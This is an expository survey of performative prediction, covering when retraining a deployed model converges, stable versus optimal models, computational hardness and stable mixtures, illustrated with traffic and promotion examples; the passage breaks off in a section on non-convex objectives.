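# Learning when the deployed policy changes its environment: open questions on stability, optimality, hidden state, multiple learners and estimating the response

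## What does it mean for a policy to change the environment it is optimised for?

Performative prediction studies models whose use changes the data they predict. Most machine learning assumes that past examples and future cases come from one distribution, which the choice of model does not affect. This assumption is harmless for a program that sorts images of galaxies, but it fails where people, markets or other programs react to a model's output. A related field, performative reinforcement learning, studies the same problem for policies, which are rules that select an action in each situation.

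Route advice, for example, can change the traffic it is based on. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, holiday traffic blocks the A13 motorway at San Bernardino in Switzerland every Easter, and navigation systems send so many cars through the surrounding villages that the villagers can no longer get through. A side road that is the fastest route in the traffic records can stop being the fastest once enough drivers take it.

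An experiment on Google Maps shows that a routing algorithm can change the travel times it has to predict. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe how Google alternated daily between its usual routing algorithm and a modified one for six months in ten large US cities. The modified version guided trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. It changed the advice for under 2% of observed trips, yet speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. Each city switched as a whole, so the comparison includes drivers who did not use the app.

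Whether advice helps can also depend on how many people follow it. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated heavy traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with anywhere from none to all of the drivers following an app. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20% of drivers followed Bing Maps; at high adoption they rose as much as 9.1% above the level with no app. The simulated services based their advice on typical traffic and never updated it, so these figures cover only the first response. In practice the service would refit its model to the new traffic, and the traffic would shift again.

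### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts. He reasoned that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that would change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument.

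Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or towards the underdog. If the forecast ŷ and the outcome are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when ŷ is public, then a correct public forecast is a solution of ŷ = R(ŷ). The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0 or positive at ŷ = 1, so if R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some ŷ in that range. For example, if an underdog effect gives a candidate the vote share R(ŷ) = 0.6 − 0.2ŷ, a forecast of 60% produces a vote of 48%, but a forecast of 50% comes true.

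The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

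*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes much of the first difficulty by proving that a forecaster who does not know R can learn from repeated forecasts and outcomes. The method runs an online forecasting algorithm for n rounds, then picks at random among the rules it used. The systematic gap between forecasts and outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if R has jumps. Randomness makes this possible. Suppose the outcome is 1 for every forecast below one half and 0 for every forecast above it. No single forecast away from the jump is right, but a coin toss between a forecast just below one half and one just above it is right on average.

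Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be as bad as any available. If an event's probability always equals the published forecast, every forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a probability of 50% happen half the time. But a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, the worst possible here, while a forecast of 100% makes the event certain and has no error. Correctness, the only criterion in the 1954 papers, is therefore not enough to decide which forecast to publish.

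### The formal framework

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is called a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. Earlier economic work dealt mainly with a central forecast of a single aggregate number. Their framework covers models that make a separate prediction for each person, and it allows both people's features and their outcomes to change in response to the model.

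A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A data point, z, could for example be a loan applicant's finances together with whether the applicant repaid. Deploying a model means putting it into use, after which the environment can respond. The *distribution map* D maps each deployed model θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that then arises. In the basic framework, D has no memory, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed.

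A loss ℓ(z; θ) scores the model on a data point, with lower values better. The risk of θ on data from a distribution Q is its expected loss there:

Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q.

Ordinary supervised learning minimises this for one fixed Q. The *performative risk* is the expected loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces, so θ enters twice:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

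A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ.

It is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the environment its own deployment produces:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over θ.

In the second formula the data stay put while θ varies. That is also how retraining works, the standard remedy when a model's data have shifted. Each round fits the best model to the data that the last one produced, and deploys it:

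θₜ₊₁ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) over θ.

A stable model is therefore one that retraining returns unchanged.

The loss need not measure accuracy. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, observe that once predictions shape outcomes, a loss can also encode which outcomes are desirable. For example, a school that predicts which students will drop out uses the predictions to decide whom to help, so it wants its high-risk predictions to be wrong.

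Three constants describe how strongly everything reacts. *Sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The yardstick is the earth mover's distance W₁, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

*Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss (its gradient in θ, written ∇ℓ) can change when the data point changes:

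‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖,

and Perdomo and colleagues ask for the same bound when θ changes instead. *Curvature*, μ, is the strong convexity constant of the loss. It guarantees that the loss rises above each of its tangent lines at least as fast as a parabola:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

The higher the curvature, the less a small shift in the data moves the best model. The three constants combine into the feedback strength ρ = εβ/μ, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ρ is below 1.

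### A platform chooses how much to promote

Suppose a platform sets a promotion level x. Promotion costs x²/2 and brings in x times the customers' response z, so the loss is cost minus revenue:

ℓ(z; x) = x²/2 − xz.

Promotion also builds demand. The average response is 1 + εx, with ε = 0.25, and the random variation around it does not depend on x. The slope of the loss is x − z, which gives β = 1 and μ = 1, so the feedback strength is 0.25.

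If the platform takes the current average response z̄ as given, the best level is x = z̄. One round of retraining therefore replaces x by 1 + 0.25x. Starting from no promotion, the levels are 0, 1, 1.25, 1.3125, converging to the stable point 4/3, which solves x = 1 + 0.25x. Each round reduces the distance to the stable point to a quarter of its previous value.

To find the optimum, put the response into the loss before minimising:

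PR(x) = x²/2 − x(1 + 0.25x) = 0.25x² − x.

This is lowest at x = 2.

| Promotion level x | Average response it produces | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.859 |
| 1.3125 | 1.328 | −0.882 |
| 4/3 (stable) | 1.333 | −0.889 |
| 2 (optimal) | 1.5 | −1 |

Retraining thus reaches only about eight-ninths of the attainable profit, and more data would not help. The slope of the performative risk is the sum of x − z̄, the effect of changing x while customers stay as they are, and −0.25x, which comes from the effect of x on the customers. Retraining drives the first term to zero but leaves out the second. At the stable point the second term is −1/3, so a little more promotion would lower the loss.

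The platform would draw the opposite conclusion from its own records. With customers as they are at the stable point, raising promotion to 2 appears to worsen the loss from −0.889 to −0.667. The response rises to 1.5, bringing the loss down to −1, only after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reach a low risk. Learning fits the present data better, while steering moves the data somewhere more favourable. They also note that one can check stability by collecting data under the current model and testing whether another model would do better on them. There is no such check for optimality, because those data do not in general show what would happen under a different model.

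Retraining would move the platform away from the optimum at x = 2. Average demand there is 1.5, and on those data a promotion level of 1.5 looks better, with an apparent loss of −1.125. If the platform cuts promotion to that level, demand falls to 1.375 and the actual loss is about −0.94, which is worse than at x = 2. Further retraining brings the promotion level back down to 4/3.

The same arithmetic arises in pure forecasting. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X equals +1 or −1, the model predicts an event with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + bX + εθX, where b is a fixed bias. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = b/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = b/(1 − 2ε). Suppose b = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. When X = 1, the stable model forecasts 63.3% and the event happens 63.3% of the time, while the optimal model forecasts 70% and the event happens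 65% of the time. The optimal model is less well calibrated but has lower squared error (0.230 against 0.232), because its exaggerated forecast makes the event more predictable.

### Two equilibria and a running total

In game theory, the stable point is a Nash equilibrium and the optimum is a Stackelberg equilibrium, if we treat the customers as a second player whose preferred response to promotion x is z = 1 + 0.25x. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best given the other's, so x = z and z = 1 + 0.25x, which gives x = 4/3. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and takes the other's reaction into account, which gives x = 2.

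Perdomo and colleagues state the Stackelberg correspondence for strategic classification, in which people adjust their features to get a better result from a classifier. The Nash correspondence follows from the definition of stability when D is the population's best response. Both correspondences assume a population with goals. A patient's illness may respond to a treatment decision, but it has no goals, so in that case stability is only a fixed point. The game-theoretic reading does show that the optimum requires commitment, because the platform has to keep x = 2 even though x = 1.5 would perform best on its latest data.

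A learner that experiments while in use also pays for its mistakes along the way. *Regret* is its total loss over time minus the loss of a stated benchmark. With the optimum as the benchmark, the regret after T deployments is

Regret(T) = PR(θ₁) + … + PR(θ_T) − T·PR(θ_PO).

In the promotion example, the first four deployments accumulate a regret of about 1.51, and every later round adds roughly 0.11, so the total grows without limit. If regret is measured against the stable point instead, the total never exceeds 1.07. The same decisions look like failure or success depending on the benchmark, so a regret bound means little unless the benchmark is known. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) compares the learner's problem to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns about slot machines only by playing them. The learner has an advantage over the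 gambler because each deployment reveals a whole distribution of data as well as a payoff.

### Drift, decision processes and gaming

A performative response can look just like ordinary drift, because in both cases a model's accuracy decays after launch. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish the two by cause. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a triage model may itself alter when patients arrive. In principle, keeping the model fixed would tell them apart, because drift would continue while a response without memory would stop changing. Real data often contain both, which makes the results of this test harder to interpret.

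In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, actions change the state of the world. An action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A new policy visits different states, but these probabilities stay the same, so old records of what followed a given action in a given state remain valid. In a policy-dependent environment, the probabilities and rewards also depend on the deployed policy π, so we write the probabilities as P_π(s′ | s, a). For example, a driver who turns onto a side road at 8:30 takes the same action under any routing policy, but the delay that follows depends on where the policy has sent everyone else.

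The boundary depends on what counts as an action. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe basic performative prediction as a special decision process in which deploying a model is the action. Perdomo and colleagues conversely treat reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, because the policy affects which states appear in the data. Both descriptions are valid, but they blur the distinction that matters for reusing old data.

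Performativity is also broader than deliberate gaming. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model predicting school success counts the books in the home. Drivers who jam a recommended road, however, are trying to get home, not to manipulate the model. The borrower in the standard banking example isn't cheating either. The bank predicts a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Models of gaming usually assume that people change their features while the true outcome stays the same. In the bank's case the outcome itself changes, and this would happen even if borrowers had no way to cheat on the bank's questionnaire.

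### Where the difficulty lies

The promotion example is easy because it makes five assumptions, and real settings often violate several of them at once. First, the response is weak; with ε = 1.5 instead of 0.25, retraining would give 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. Second, customers react at once, so each round of data reflects the current promotion level, whereas real habits and reputations take time to form. Third, the platform observes everything that governs their response. Fourth, no competitor's promotions also change these customers' behaviour. Fifth, the platform knows the formula 1 + εx; without it, the platform could not compute the optimum and would have to learn the response by trying promotion levels that may turn out to be poor.

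## When does repeated retraining settle down, and what happens when the response is strong?

Retraining always settles down if the feedback strength ρ = εβ/μ is below 1. With a stronger response it may still converge, but it may also cycle forever or run to the edge of the permitted range. Work published in 2026 showed that finding a single stable model is intractable in general, but that if the loss is convex, a learner can always find a stable mixture, which is a probability distribution over models from which it draws the one to deploy.

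### Why weak feedback leads to a stable model

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after the deployment of θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

To see why, let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the two retrained models. Let g(φ) be the average gradient of the loss at φ on data from D(θ), and let g′(φ) be the same average on data from D(θ′).

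1. Since a minimises the loss on D(θ), a small move from a towards b cannot lower that loss, so g(a)·(b − a) ≥ 0. Curvature makes the slope rise along the way, which gives g(b)·(b − a) ≥ μ‖b − a‖².
2. Since b minimises the loss on D(θ′), a small move from b towards a cannot lower that loss either, so g′(b)·(b − a) ≤ 0.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (g(b) − g′(b))·(b − a) ≥ μ‖b − a‖².
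4. The gradients g(b) and g′(b) differ only because the data differ. The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. Hence ‖g(b) − g′(b)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

Together, the last two steps give μ‖b − a‖² ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖·‖b − a‖, and dividing by μ‖b − a‖ gives the result.

If ρ is below 1, each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the models converge. They converge to the same stable model from any starting point, because if there were two, retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. Reducing that distance to a millionth of its initial value takes at most 10 rounds at ρ = 0.25 but can take about 1,375 at ρ = 0.99.

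This argument assumes unlimited data in every round. Perdomo and colleagues' result for retraining on finite samples requires ρ below one half and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved a tight bound on how fast methods that use only the latest data set can converge, and showed that a learner can beat this bound by reusing data sets from earlier deployments.

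### How retraining fails

Old data can make a larger difference when the response is strong. In a variant of the promotion example, promotion annoys customers. The platform can choose any level from 0 to 10, and the average response is 1 − 1.2x, where a negative value means cancellations exceed new orders. Sensitivity ignores the sign of the response, so ρ = 1.2.

Starting from no promotion, the platform sees a response of 1 and raises promotion to 1. The response falls to −0.2, so the platform cuts promotion back to 0, and the cycle repeats. A stable level does exist, since x = 1 − 1.2x has the solution x = 1/2.2, or about 0.4545. If the platform instead refits to all its data, it sets promotion to the average of all responses so far, which approaches the stable level.

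| Round | Refitting to the latest data | Refitting to all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.448 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.451 |

Averaging works here because each new round has less weight than the last, so the platform stops overshooting. Averaging would not help against strong positive feedback. With a response of 1 + 1.5x, both procedures push promotion up to the limit of 10. The response there is 16, so the platform would promote more if it could. The limit is therefore a stable point, and it is also the optimum. When ρ is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but retraining may still converge.

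The theorem's other conditions also matter. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature. The model θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. If the deployed θ is positive, then y is positive and retraining picks −1; if θ is negative, retraining picks 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, unless it starts at the stable point 0.

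A stable model exists in all these examples. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one always exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the permitted set of models is closed and bounded, and the sensitivity is finite. Finite sensitivity rules out jumps in the response, and without it there may be no stable model. In the earlier threshold example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Under squared loss, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no other procedure could find a single stable forecast because none exists.

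Such jumps arise whenever someone acts on a cutoff. A doctor may treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, or a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then change whether the person gets treatment or help, and so change the outcome.

### When finding a stable model is computationally hard

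Refitting to all the data worked in the promotion example, but finding a stable model can be hard even where one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Both problems are complete for PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions must exist but may be hard to find. The problem that defines this class is to find the end of a path, given its start, in an enormous graph where every node has at most one way in and one way out. The path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps, and no efficient shortcut is known.

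The proof turns an arbitrary fixed-point problem into a retraining problem. Its loss is the promotion loss with d promotion levels instead of one:

ℓ(z; x) = ½‖x‖² − x·z, with response z = g(x).

One round of retraining replaces x by g(x), just as it replaced x by 1 + 0.25x in the original example. Now let T be any map of the permitted set into itself that stretches distances by at most a factor L, and suppose we want a solution of x = T(x). Choose a small number λ and let the response be

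g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

A promotion plan is stable under this response exactly when x = T(x). The response stretches distances by at most 1 + λL, so we can bring ρ as close to 1 as we like by making λ small. However, a smaller λ requires a more precise stable plan. Since g(x) − x = λ(T(x) − x), solving the original problem with an error of at most δ′ requires a stable plan with an error of at most δ = λδ′. Hard problems therefore appear once ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the allowed error δ.

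Anagnostides and colleagues sharpened this for a quadratic loss and a response that is linear apart from a constant, with every parameter between 0 and 1. Finding a stable model to accuracy δ is then PPAD-hard even when the feedback strength ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 at δ = 0.001. The difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters, because one has to work out which parameters lie at 0, which at 1 and which in between, and d parameters allow 3ᵈ combinations. Without the limits, a stable model would just solve a system of linear equations.

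They also proved a lower bound for algorithms that can only propose a model and observe the model that retraining produces from it. The number of trials such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with d, even for a fixed accuracy. This bound does not depend on any assumption about PPAD.

For ρ up to 1, by contrast, efficient algorithms exist, although plain retraining can cycle at ρ = 1. If the response is z = −x, for example, retraining flips between x and −x and never reaches the stable point 0. When ρ ≤ 1, a retraining step never points away from a stable model, so the efficient method can rule out about half of the remaining region with each trial. In the annoyed-customers example, retraining moves up from 0 and down from 1, so the stable level lies between them. In one dimension this search works for any continuous response, but with many parameters and ρ above 1, a retraining step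 can point away from a stable model.

A little room remains just above 1. The table shows what Anagnostides and colleagues report for finding one stable model to accuracy δ.

| Feedback strength | Finding a single stable model |
|---|---|
| ρ < 1 | Retraining converges, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1 − ρ) |
| ρ = 1 | Retraining can cycle, but other methods take time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
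| ρ − 1 at most of order δ⁴ | Still polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
| ρ − 1 at most a small multiple of δ | Polynomial in 1/δ, by an algorithm that Jelena Diakonikolas published in 2025 |
| ρ − 1 at most a larger multiple of δ | PPAD-hard |

The last two rows differ only in the constant that multiplies δ, so little is left to discover about the general case. Hardness proofs don't settle specific applications, because they concern worst-case responses. For example, the complexity of finding a stable model in ordinary strategic classification is still open. Anagnostides and colleagues proved hardness only for a variant in which the institution also influences how difficult it is for people to game the classifier, and they suspect that the ordinary problem is easier to solve.

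### Stable mixtures for any response

A learner that may randomise can avoid both obstacles, the missing stable points and the hard ones. A mixture is stable to accuracy δ if, when θ is drawn from the mixture and z from D(θ),

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + δ for every fixed model θ′.

The data on both sides come from the models that the learner deploys. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that any no-regret algorithm produces such a mixture for any distribution map, even if the map has jumps and however strongly people respond.

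Regret has a different benchmark here from the performative optimum. In each of T rounds the learner deploys θₜ, observes one data point zₜ from D(θₜ) and adds up its losses. It then compares the total with that of the best fixed model on the same data:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T on every possible sequence of data. This guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the next data point. A population that reacts to the model is no worse than such an opponent, so the result needs no assumption about how the population responds.

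The mixture simply gives equal weight to θ₁, …, θ_T. To check its stability against a fixed alternative θ′, let aₜ be the observed advantage of θ′ in round t, and Aₜ its expected advantage on data from D(θₜ):

aₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′), Aₜ = E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′)].

The mixture is stable if the average of the Aₜ is close to zero or negative for every θ′. We can write each term as Aₜ = aₜ + (Aₜ − aₜ). The observed advantages aₜ add up to at most Regret(T), by definition. The differences Aₜ − aₜ are sampling errors. The past data determine θₜ, and zₜ is then a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so each error averages zero given everything that came before. Such errors are called martingale differences, and their expected total is zero even though each θₜ depends on earlier draws. In expectation, therefore, no alternative beats the mixture by more than Regret(T)/T.

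Known regret bounds translate directly into rates. Let D be the diameter of the permitted set and G the largest possible gradient. For convex losses, online gradient descent, which takes one small step against the gradient of the latest loss, gives

δ ≤ 1.5·GD/√T.

For losses with curvature μ, suitable gradient steps and refitting to all past data both give

δ ≤ (G²/2μ)·(1 + log T)/T.

With all constants equal to 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds under the first bound and about 340 under the second. Squared loss and logistic loss do not have the required curvature in every direction, but a second-order algorithm called online Newton step achieves a rate of about d·log(T)/T for them. The faster rates hold on average over the random data. Farina and Perdomo also proved a high-probability guarantee, but its error shrinks only like 1/√T, and it is not known whether this can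 be improved.

Retraining went wrong in the promotion example because the platform ignored old data. When it refits only to the latest data, it cycles between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of these levels has an average loss of 0.35, while a constant level of 0.4 would have had an average loss of −0.08 on the same data. The cycle is therefore far from stable even as a mixture, whereas refitting to all the data has no regret.

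In the threshold example, refitting to all past outcomes produces the forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The outcomes soon alternate between 0 and 1, and no fixed forecast does better than 1/2 on such data. The mixture of forecasts becomes stable, although no single forecast is stable. It also approaches the performative optimum, which is 1/2 in this example.

### What a mixture gives up

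A stable mixture is compared only with alternatives that stay the same throughout. Suppose the learner in the threshold example deploys 0.5 on half of all days and 0.49 on the others. Pooled over all days, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so another fixed forecast would gain almost nothing. But every outcome is 1 on the days with 0.49 and 0 on the days with 0.5, so an analyst who looked at the two groups separately would want to replace 0.49 with 1 and 0.5 with 0. The mixture removes the incentive to retrain only if the learner pools the data and ignores which model produced them. The corresponding concept in game theory is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium for the same reason.

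Randomising also means that two people with identical records can receive different predictions. This may be acceptable for a recommendation but hard to defend for a loan.

The guarantee does not cover the last model the algorithm produces, which is the one an organisation would normally keep. The last model converges when ρ is below 1. For ρ above 1, no efficient procedure can guarantee a stable last model for every response with finite sensitivity, because such a procedure would solve the PPAD-hard problems described earlier. The last model sometimes converges anyway, as in the promotion example, but no general theory yet identifies the strong responses for which this happens.

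Finally, even the guarantee for mixtures requires a convex loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the data point always equals the deployed model, z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². The loss falls as the model gets farther from the data, but the data always move with the deployed model. For every mixture of models between 0 and 1, some fixed model has a loss at least 0.25 lower on the data the mixture produces. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

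### The number of deployments

Most organisations cannot deploy new models thousands of times. Farina and Perdomo mention a large social media platform that may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Their second paper reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly d·log(1/δ), again for any distribution map.

The method tracks a region of alternatives that might still be better than every model deployed so far. It deploys a model from the middle of this region, collects a batch of data and computes the average gradient. The gradient shows which directions would lower the loss on those data, and the method keeps only the half of the region that lies in those directions. It repeats these steps until the region is so small that no alternative looks clearly better than all the deployed models at once. By the minimax theorem,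 one can then weight the deployed models so that no alternative looks clearly better than the mixture. The weights can be computed from the stored gradients without further deployment.

Ignoring constants, with 10 parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, d·log(1/δ) is about 46 for the new method, compared with 1/δ² = 10,000 for gradient descent. With a million parameters, the new method's figure rises to about 4.6 million, while gradient descent's stays at 10,000 because it does not depend on d. The new method therefore suits small models, or large models in which an organisation adjusts only a few parameters.

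Farina and Perdomo also proved that the method is close to the best possible if δ is below about 1/d. In the worst case, any algorithm then needs at least a constant times the smaller of 1/δ² and d·log(1/δ) deployments. They proved this by recasting an ordinary convex optimisation problem as a performative one, so that each deployment reveals no more than one evaluation of the function and its gradient. It is still unknown how many deployments a large model needs at moderate accuracy, and whether a learner could use less data by deploying more often, or deploy less often by using more data.

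When feedback is weak (ρ at most 1), the mixture is unnecessary because the average of its models is itself a stable model, to the same accuracy. At ρ = 1, where retraining flips between x and −x, the average is the stable point 0. Averaging gives the first method that provably finds a stable model from finite data at exactly ρ = 1. The resources it needs do not increase as ρ approaches 1, whereas the number of rounds needed for repeated retraining grows without limit.

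### Regularisation and stable signals

Retraining can also converge under strong feedback if the learner adds a penalty for large parameters, known as regularisation. This penalty, normally used to stop a model from fitting noise, also increases the curvature μ and so lowers the feedback strength. In the annoyed-customers example, adding a penalty of x²/2 raises the curvature from 1 to 2 and lowers ρ from 1.2 to 0.6. The promotion levels then run 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.38 and converge to 0.3125. This differs from the original stable level of 0.4545 because the penalty changes the problem the platform is solving.

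What the changed problem converges to is the subject of *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). Hardt assumes that part of the prediction target does not depend on the model. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the platform deploys the predictor h, the average watch time of a video with features x is

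E[Y | X = x] = s(x) + k·h(x).

The stable signal s could be the video's quality, and k measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The central assumption is this affine form, a fixed part plus a multiple of the prediction. The mix of videos people see may change in almost any way, as long as no type of video disappears.

With squared loss and a penalty λh(x)², each round of retraining gives

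fₜ₊₁ = (s + k·fₜ)/(1 + λ).

The distance to the fixed point changes by the factor k/(1 + λ) per round, so retraining converges whenever |k| < 1 + λ. The limit is

f = s/(1 + λ − k).

Every prediction is then the same positive multiple of the stable signal, and the predictions rank the videos by quality. Hardt describes this as convergence to the direction of the signal.

Suppose that video A has quality 2 and video B has quality 1, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 10 for B. Let k = 3, so the feedback is three times the prediction. Without a penalty, the initial mistake grows with each retraining, as the predictions for A run 0, 2, 8, 26 and those for B run 10, 31, 94, 283. With a penalty of λ = 5, the prediction for A rises towards 0.667 and the prediction for B falls towards 0.333, and A is ahead by the fifth retraining.

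Regularised retraining ranks the videos correctly but underestimates their watch times. In the limit, the platform predicts a watch time of 0.667 for A, while the actual average is 2 + 3 × 0.667 = 4. Outcomes are 1 + λ times the predictions, here 6 times. The performatively stable predictor for the original squared loss is s/(1 − k), which predicts −1 for A and −0.5 for B if we measure watch time relative to some baseline. These predictions are correct, since 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1 for A, but they rank B, the worse video, first. For k above 1, a platform under this model therefore has to choose between correct predictions and a ranking by quality.

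The platform must also know enough about k to choose a large enough penalty, and it can estimate k from successive retrained models. If only the ranking matters, it can instead rescale the predictor to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proved that the predictor then converges to the direction of the signal for every positive k, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. Let φₜ be the angle between the predictor and the signal, and ‖s‖ the size of the signal. Each round multiplies tan(φₜ/2) by at most k/(‖s‖ + k). If quality contributes 10% and the platform's own influence 90%, this factor is 0.9, and reducing tan(φₜ/2) to a tenth of its initial value takes at most 22 rounds.

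These results cover strong feedback that the contraction theorem excludes, but they depend on the affine form. Hardt extends them to probabilities whose log-odds are affine in the prediction, and to feedback that differs between items or changes over time. Allowing feedback to differ between items weakens the conclusion about ranking. If video A has quality 2 and k = 1 while video B has quality 1 and k = 4, a penalty of λ = 5 leads to predictions of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. B ranks higher despite its lower quality because it benefits more from exposure. A penalty of λ = 20 restores the right order, with predictions of 0.1 for A and 0.059 for B. A response with a cutoff, as in the threshold example, does not fit the affine form.

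### How bad a stable model can be

Retraining that converges without help may still converge to the worst available model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can maximise the performative risk, and that its risk can exceed the minimum by any margin. In their example, this happens when ρ is between one half and 1, where retraining is certain to converge.

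A variant of the promotion example has the same property. Suppose a platform can tilt its promotion towards one product line (positive x) or another (negative x), with x between −10 and 10. Customers come to prefer whichever line it promotes, with an average response of 0.75x. Retraining multiplies the tilt by 0.75 each round, so the tilt converges to 0. The performative risk is x²/2 − 0.75x² = −0.25x², which is highest at 0 and falls to −25 at either end. Retraining therefore leaves the platform with no profit, although fully promoting either line would have been profitable.

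Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2L_zε/μ of every optimal one. In the tilt example L_z is 10, so the bound is 15. The true distance is 10, and the bound excludes nothing because no permitted tilt is more than 10 from the stable point. The bound is useful when ε is small, and it does not apply to responses with jumps, for which ε is infinite.

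No comparable bound exists for stable mixtures under arbitrary responses. Farina and Perdomo therefore ask which natural conditions on the distribution map would make stable solutions also optimal. Refitting to all past data leads to the best possible risk in the threshold example and the worst in the tilt example. The stability gap shrinks to zero in both, so a platform cannot use it to tell the two situations apart.

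## How can a learner find the best model when the objective is not convex?

A learner can minimise a convex function by moving downhill, because every local minimum of such a function is also a global one. The performative risk may not be convex, even when the loss is, because the environment responds to the model. The loss itself can also be non-convex, as with neural networks.

### When the response destroys convexity

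In the promotion example the loss is convex in the promotion level x, but the performative risk is

PR(x) = x²/2 − x(1 + εx) = (½ − ε)x² − x,

which curves downwards once ε exceeds one half. Suppose ε = 0.6 and the platform can choose any level from 0 to 10. The feedback strength is 0.6, so retraining still converges. It ends at x = 2.5 with a risk of −3.125, while the optimum is x = 10 with a risk of −20.

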